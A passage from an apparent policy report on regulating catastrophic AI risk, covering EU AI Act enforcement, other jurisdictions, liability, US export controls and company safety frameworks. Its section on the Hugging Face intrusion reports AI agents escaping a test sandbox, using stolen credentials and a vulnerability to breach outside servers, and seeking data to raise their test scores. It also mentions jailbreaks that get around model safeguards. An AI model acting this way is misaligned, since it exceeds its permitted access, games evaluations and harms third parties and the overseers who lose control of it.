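### How a signatory decides that a risk is acceptable

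The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adopts the stronger reading. Independent experts wrote the code, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the act. Those that don't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

A signatory begins by listing the systemic risks its model might pose. It must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

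The signatory then compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. In biology, for example, a lower tier might cover models that save a trained scientist some time, and a higher tier might cover models that guide a novice through work that used to need an expert. The signatory must say which safeguards each tier would require. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users may get around the safeguards.

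The signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. This is a real prohibition, which no current American state law contains, but the developer both writes and applies the criteria.

Several things limit that freedom. The developer must justify its criteria in writing and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its safety framework. By the day of release, it must normally also send a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable. The framework must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted practice among developers. Signing the code is not conclusive evidence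 of compliance, so the AI Office can still reject the developer's justification.

A bank supervisor has an easier job because it starts from a ratio set by law. The AI Office has to argue that a company's own criteria are inadequate, mainly by comparing them with the state of the art. That comparison helps against a developer that falls behind its rivals, but it helps much less if all developers take large risks. SB 1047 had the same limitation.

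The code comes closest to setting an external level in its security rules. A signatory must protect its models against theft by several kinds of attacker, including outside groups not backed by a state. The code describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already have substantial tools for attack. A model's protection has to withstand an attack by this group, and the developer can't weaken the requirement by redefining it. The developer must guard against state-backed attackers, the thieves that many people worry about most, only if it expects them.

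The code's incident reporting rules are also stricter than those in the American state laws. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, even if nobody was hurt. If OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face while the code fully applied to them, the company would probably have had to report the breach even if the models had injured nobody and had not deceived it.

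The European Commission page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign need not follow the code's specific procedures, but Article 55 still requires it to mitigate risks.

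### Fines, restrictions and recalls

The AI Act, which the Commission publishes article by article with the 2026 amendments, gives the Commission a sequence of powers. *Article 91* lets it demand documents and other information from a developer. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a developer to mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

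The Commission can fine a company under *Article 101* for ignoring one of these demands, even though the act calls them "requests". The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can impose the same fines for breaking the act's other rules, including Article 55, and for supplying misleading information. It must hear the company before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

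Article 93 makes it harder for the Commission to request better safeguards from a developer than to request better documentation. The Commission can request whatever measures a developer needs to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the Union. Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. Before requesting safeguards, the Commission must evaluate the model and have a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, and it can request a restriction or recall where "necessary and appropriate".

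The requirement of a serious concern does set a risk threshold in the act itself, though a vague one. The Commission may refuse to tolerate a risk that justifies such a concern, even if the developer's criteria permit it. Like SB 1047, the act does not specify in advance whether a 2% risk is too high.

### What has happened since August 2026

The safety duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the Union amended the act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and for AI built into regulated products. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028, while enforcement against developers of general-purpose models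 would begin as planned.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. These are informal exchanges with developers about how they assess and reduce risk, and the AI Office had been holding them for a year. It planned to use its new powers where these talks were not enough.

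The AI Office took the first formal step within a month, sending two sets of information requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. *EU-Kommission* (2026), from the German trade site etailment, linked the requests to incidents in which models had broken out of their test environments, and reported that the Commission was building secure facilities to test advanced models itself.

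By October 11 the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article says more than 30 companies' replies were about safety, which seems to conflate the two sets of requests. It correctly stresses that a request for information is neither a finding of breach nor a penalty. The Commission had thus used only the first of its powers and could still use the more important ones.

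The credibility of the threat depends partly on staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. The office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose formal alerts can prompt it to evaluate a model. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may matter more than headcount because the office could learn where to look from a few well-informed complaints.

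### The test cases in Europe

A signatory could release a model with a 2% chance of causing catastrophe without anyone's permission, if its own criteria accepted that risk. It would send the AI Office its justification and put the model on the market the same day. The AI Office might answer that the criteria were indefensible, evaluate the model and request its withdrawal. It would be acting before harm but after release, and withdrawal would achieve little if the developer had published the weights. Under the code, the developer could also easily avoid the embarrassing figure by describing the same risk as "moderate".

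The weakened policy would face more obstacles in the EU than in the United States. The developer would have to record how and why it had changed its framework, send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, and show that the result was still state of the art. If it used no independent evaluator, it would also have to justify that. But the code does not appear to give outside evaluators a veto. A signatory must explain whether and how their input affected its decision, so a promise to consider the outside team's advice could be enough. The release would probably be lawful if the developer could show that the remaining biological risk was acceptable.

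If a developer builds an unreleased model from the same initial training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission considers the two to be the same model. On that reading, the duties to assess and mitigate risk also apply to the unreleased version.

The act is harder to apply to a model from an entirely new training run. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and that its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer that keeps a newly trained model in an American data centre and uses it only for research has a good argument that the act does not apply.

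The European Commission says that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others in the Union, or if it affects people's rights there, but this interpretation is untested. Running thousands of copies of a model to write the developer's next commercial model might well count as essential if the new model is sold in the Union. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that an exception for purely internal processes, which applies when a company builds a model into its own AI system, does not cover models with systemic risk. It is still not fully settled whether the Act covers models used internally for research that never leads to a European product.

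The act is clearer for a model on its way to the European market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will cross the threshold, and the code requires it to assess risks throughout development. The Commission had promised that the AI Office would explain which obligations apply before a model's release, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines that followed. The Commission's powers under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model work only if the model is available to somebody. For an internal model, the Commission would have to request safeguards and rely on the threat of a fine.

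### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea has the closest equivalent to Article 55. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires developers of systems trained with computing power above a threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as in the American laws.

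Like the European act, the Korean act does not set an acceptable level of risk, but its penalties are much weaker. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The fine for ignoring the order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government planned a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The order and the publicity would matter far more to a frontier developer than the fine.

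China has stronger controls but aims them mainly at dangers other than catastrophe. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. A 2025 national standard also sets numerical pass marks, such as requiring at least 90% of a sample of a model's answers to be acceptable. The standard shows that a state can set a measurable test for a general-purpose model, though counting forbidden answers is much easier than measuring the chance of a catastrophe.

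The Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover the unreleased model. Chinese work on catastrophic risk has mostly produced voluntary frameworks. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and other bodies published in September 2025, discusses weapons misuse and loss of control. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, proposes "red lines" that developers should not cross, but neither document makes crossing them unlawful.

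Britain has no statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but under agreements with the developers. In a speech on November 30, 2026, published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

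A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that Britain is a modest market for companies based elsewhere, and a rule shared by the G20 would cover far more of them. But the G20 cannot legislate, so a compact would bind developers only after national parliaments had turned it into law, and until then Britain is asking other countries for independent checks that it does not require at home.

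| Jurisdiction | Binding duty to reduce catastrophic risk | Who decides what is acceptable | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | The developer first; the Commission can overrule it | Yes, for models on the market |
| South Korea | Yes, above 10^26 operations | The developer, with reports to the ministry | An order to stop or correct a violation, with a very small fine |
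| China | None specific to frontier models | The state, for the content of public services | Yes, for public services |
| Britain | None specific to frontier models | The developer | None specific to frontier models |

Outside the United States, the claim is partly true. It holds for Britain, and for China as far as frontier catastrophic risk is concerned. South Korea imposes a legal duty, but a developer could break it at almost no financial cost. The claim is false for new models on sale in the European Union, where the law requires developers to reduce systemic risk and the Commission can demand a model's withdrawal before harm occurs. The Union has a weak floor, similar to a duty of reasonable care that a regulator can invoke in advance. How much it requires will remain uncertain until the Commission rejects a developer's judgment of what risk is acceptable. The act applies to models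 sold in the Union wherever the developer is based, so it also binds American developers for as long as they want to sell their best models there.

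## Liability, criminal law and emergency powers as a substitute

Even without a statute on frontier AI, American developers have to obey the laws that apply to every business. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, complains that AI executives talk as if they operated in a legal vacuum. She argues that product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to them, and several judges have let lawsuits against AI companies go past the first stage. The law review article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking.

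If existing law deters catastrophic risks well enough, a regulatory floor is unnecessary. But Khan thinks Congress must also legislate, and suggests mandatory testing and independent supervision.

### What a claimant or prosecutor would have to prove

If a terrorist used a frontier model to help make a virus that killed thousands of people, a victim's family could sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the death.

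Reasonable care can require more than common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A court could therefore find every frontier developer careless, even if they would all pass a test that compared them with one another.

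Causation would be harder to prove. The developer could argue that the terrorist would have got the same help from another model or a textbook, or that a deliberate crime broke the link between its conduct and the death. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators stay liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility.

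The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, who together with Ball also argued for regulating companies rather than models, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main form of liability for AI developers. He expects tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, to govern most of frontier AI development as long as regulation before release stays weak.

In a product liability case, the family would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the death. They might first have to persuade the court that a model is a "product". Florida raised this issue in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users. Two of the suit's ten claims are for product liability and two are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Software companies also disclaim liability in their terms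 of service. Courts rejected such disclaimers for physical goods but still accept them for software, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. But a disclaimer shouldn't bind someone who never agreed to it, and most victims of an engineered virus wouldn't have agreed to one.

Consumer protection law is easier to use before a catastrophe, because a state attorney general can seek penalties or a court order without linking the company's conduct to a particular death. But the state must show an unfair or deceptive practice, and a developer that had warned everyone about the danger would have a good defense against a charge of deception.

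Criminal law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind. Helping someone commit murder is generally a crime only if the helper intended to help. Willems, in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice*, discusses *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a civil case in which a court allowed claims against the publisher of a murder manual. The publisher had conceded that it meant to assist murderers, an unusual concession that no frontier developer is likely to make. Manslaughter can rest on recklessness instead, but prosecutors would have to show that particular people knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. That could be difficult in a large company, where dozens of people may each have known only part of what was wrong.

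The law is less settled when a model acts on its own. Some scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee, whose employer must pay for wrongs the employee commits at work. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, this rule applies only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and a model currently has no legal duties to breach. The developer can still be liable for its own carelessness. California's AB 316 also bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

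### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a claimant certain to win can't collect more than the company has. This weakens the owners' incentive to avoid very large harms, as the 2% release showed. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in the 1980s.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $5 billion. If the release would earn $7 billion in profit and bring no other benefit, the owners would gain $2 billion on average, while society would lose $3 billion.

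The owners would also spend too little on safeguards. A $3 billion safeguard that halves the risk would save society $5 billion but save the owners only $2.5 billion, so they wouldn't buy it. A worse catastrophe wouldn't change their calculation. If the harm rose to $10 trillion, society's expected loss would rise to $100 billion, but the owners' would stay at $5 billion.

Managers also care about their reputations, their freedom and other people's lives, so they may be more careful than this calculation suggests. But the calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins, so it overstates how well liability deters.

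One proposed remedy is strict liability, which would let victims recover damages without proving carelessness. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, proposes treating advanced AI as ultrahazardous, a category that courts have applied to activities such as blasting. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

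Strict liability makes cases easier to prove, but it doesn't give the company more money to pay damages. It can even deter less than negligence does. Under strict liability, the owners in the example refuse the $3 billion safeguard because it saves them only $2.5 billion. Under negligence, buying the safeguard could count as reasonable care, and the company would then owe nothing if the catastrophe happened anyway. The owners would buy it, because spending $3 billion would remove an expected loss of $5 billion. However, a careful company's victims would get nothing, and the incentive works only if the company can predict which safeguards a court will require. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways.

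Compulsory insurance would make more money available to compensate victims. If an insurer covered the second $500 billion of harm and charged a premium that matched the risk, the owners would face the full expected loss of $10 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. But insurers have no history of AI catastrophes on which to base a premium, and an insurer that can't pay $500 billion has the same distorted incentives as the developer. In nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm itself.

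Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses, in which a catastrophe almost happened. In the example, the owners ignore $5 billion of expected harm. If the same release had a 10% chance of causing a near miss that led to a lawsuit, an award of $50 billion for each near miss would add the missing $5 billion to their expected costs. American courts are unlikely to award that much, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, the award would have to be 5,000 times the compensation. A legislature could set large civil penalties for near misses instead, but that would require new law, and the objection was that new law is unnecessary.

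### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, at least one of them unreleased. It had switched off the usual safeguards because it expected the sandbox to contain the models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The models reached the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

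Hugging Face, or any other company the models broke into, could sue OpenAI for negligence. Altman or other executives could be personally liable if evidence tied their own decisions to the breach. Anti-hacking law fits less well because it mainly targets people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's staff intended the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't establish that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing.

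A negligence case would depend on whether OpenAI should have expected the escape. An essay in Lawfare observed that when OpenAI disclosed the breach, it attributed it to how capable its models were rather than to a badly configured sandbox. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the opposite view, calling the attack foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

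Enforcement began when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and a coalition of attorneys general demanded more information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on September 29. The group alleges that about 700 agents took part in the hack, looking for data that would raise their test scores (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

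California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would total only $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, though it could count differently. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. These demands could cost OpenAI far more than that $200,000. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had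 published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

All the reported enforcement was civil, although OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement. California's suit took four months, and Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents. Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, was not a party to the non-profit's suit and had worked with OpenAI on the response to the breach. Liability depends on victims wanting to sue, and a victim may prefer to stay on good terms with a powerful company in its industry.

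Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing law is probably enough. Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, quotes him saying that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mainly needs enforcement and some adaptation to AI. He had also called for meaningful penalties. He may well be right about a breach of this size, which had an identifiable victim and a defendant that could afford to pay, but after a catastrophe there might be neither. Townhall goes further and wants the government to punish actual harms instead of making policy around speculative catastrophes. That approach gives the least protection when the first actual harm is a catastrophe.

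### The June 2026 export controls

In the spring of 2026, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had chosen to release Claude Mythos Preview widely. Within a few months, the American government forced the company to withdraw two newer models. An executive order on voluntary testing had expressly barred mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

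The government never published the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't check its account against the government's reasons.

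Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but had never used one so broadly.

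The controls ended on June 30, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing them. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

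The episode shows that the government can act quickly, before anyone has proved harm, and can win commitments in return for lifting an order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that companies now know it has tools to limit a model's spread. But he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

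In *Presidential Regulation*, the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use that term for economic rules that presidents impose directly, often under national security powers, with few internal procedures and little review by courts. They find such rules less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply this criticism to the June controls. It doesn't fit exactly, because an agency issued the order, but the agency followed few of the procedures that normally distinguish its rules from a president's.

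Secrecy also made the government's motives hard to judge. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two were fighting in court, so some observers suspected the government was targeting the company. Kessler said the letter rested on an assessment of the model's risks. The instability also affected customers and allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the European Union had gained access to Mythos in early June and lost it days later. By late June, executives who had supported deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

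### The five conditions and the three test cases

None of these tools meets all five conditions of a regulatory floor. Liability and criminal law apply to nearly everyone but usually take effect too late. Export controls can take effect early, but they apply only to companies the government selects, and the government need not disclose the level of risk at which it imposes them.

| Tool | Binding | Sets a level of safety | Acts before harm | Covers every developer | Enforceable |
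|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | Vaguely: reasonable care | Rarely | Yes, if a court can reach it | If victims sue and the company can pay |
| Product and strict liability | Yes | Product defect rules do, vaguely; strict liability only puts a price on harm | No | Depends on what counts as a product or hazardous activity | If victims sue and the company can pay |
| Consumer protection and public nuisance | Yes | Vaguely | Sometimes, by court order | Yes, if a court can reach it | By state attorneys general |
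| Criminal law | Yes | Vaguely: recklessness | Rarely | Yes, if a court can reach it | If prosecutors can prove a guilty mind |
| Export controls | Yes | None published | Yes | Only companies that receive an order | Yes, and quickly |

In the 2% release, no victim could yet claim damages. An attorney general might ask a court to stop the release as a threatened public nuisance, but courts usually want to see that harm is likely, and 2% is far from likely. After a catastrophe, the published estimate would help victims and prosecutors show that the developer knew the risk, which gives developers another reason not to write one down. The Commerce Department could act on the day of release or do nothing, without having to explain either choice.

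The weakened policy would be hard to attack as deceptive because the developer published the change. If the model later helped someone make a biological weapon, the old policy would be good evidence that the developer knew of a safer practice and dropped it. The Commerce Department's probable authority for the June order also covers biological weapons, so the department could demand outside clearance as a condition of lifting an export restriction.

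General law covers unreleased models better than many rules written for products. Negligence can apply whether or not a company has sold anything, and California's case against OpenAI concerns conduct during testing. But a court order normally follows an incident, and internal AI research might cause no visible incident until a very serious one. An export order could bar a developer's foreign employees from using a model, as the June order did, but its American employees could keep using it. The government would also first have to find out that the model existed.

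## Company safety policies and voluntary accords

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the largest companies had written theirs years earlier as voluntary promises. In 2026, some companies delayed training runs and releases to keep such promises, even though the delays hurt them. That year Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, because it did not want to keep that promise alone while its rivals carried on.

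### From a test to a safeguard

In a safety framework, a developer promises to test its model for dangerous abilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, to put certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its first biological threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Above that threshold, Anthropic filters out dangerous requests, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and tightens security around the model's weights.

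The next threshold is a model that could replace the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon at least as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic's policy suggests that the industry as a whole would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the best state-backed hackers. Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to share the most likely threats with policymakers. The company has therefore published a stricter standard than it promises to meet, which is unusually candid and gives legislators a draft to work from.

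OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure, with thresholds called "critical capability levels".

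Thresholds can be hard to define even for the company that chose them. Anthropic has one for models that automate AI research, which matters most for the unreleased model in the third test case. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If the most capable models normally improve ninefold in a year, on a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling the speed means an 81-fold improvement in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if automation only made up for a slowdown from other causes. The clarification fits the threshold's purpose of detecting runaway acceleration, but Anthropic could make it without any outsider's agreement.

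Anthropic's policy covers unreleased models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. Under this policy, the developer in the third test case would have to publish some information about its system, but it could keep running thousands of copies while writing the analysis.

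Both companies also keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The statutory duty to follow a published framework may therefore apply only to these legal documents, and not to the companies' more ambitious promises.

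### Promises that depend on rivals

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind also warns in the 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

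These clauses are based on marginal risk, the amount that one company's model adds to existing dangers. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic each year. A second unguarded model might add only 0.1 percentage points, because a terrorist needs only one. The second company can truthfully say that its release barely changes the risk. But once both models are out, the first company can say the same, since withdrawing its model alone would also remove only 0.1 points. The public faces a 2.1% annual risk, yet each company can say that its model adds less than a twentieth of it. A regulatory floor that limited each model's absolute risk would bind both companies.

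Anthropic's current policy lists when the company will hold itself to a high standard, depending on where its competitors stand. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match them. If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay development.

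None of these commitments covers a close race against at least one careless rival, even though Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for in its policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations they don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

For the 2% release, Anthropic would have to explain publicly why the benefits justified the risk. If its case relied heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, would both have to approve. These are useful checks on a hasty chief executive, but the policy would not forbid the release.

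### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company said at the time that its system of safety levels implicitly required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The promise lasted until February 2026, though Anthropic revised the related provisions several times before then.

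| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic must pause if it can't meet the safeguards its models require |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise remains; fixed tests and a sixfold safety buffer give way to case-by-case arguments; full assessments come every six months instead of every three |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard for the third safety level no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
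| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise gives way to company plans, recommendations for the industry and commitments that depend on competitors |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for automated AI research |

The May 2025 change resembles the weakened policy in the second test case. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need the third level's protections. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that theft by a few skilled employees would add little. That may well be correct, but the company decided for itself that the standard was too strict just before it had to meet it.

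Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, a commitment it restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Even that version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had already created the danger, provided it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to act. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

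Anthropic described the problem as one of collective action. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would inspire similar ones elsewhere and eventually inform legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company said this had only partly worked, and blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

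These reasons are coherent, but an outsider can't easily separate them from the commercial reasons for the same decision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to such promises from AI companies. People may have joined the company, or opposed stricter laws, because they believed the earlier promise.

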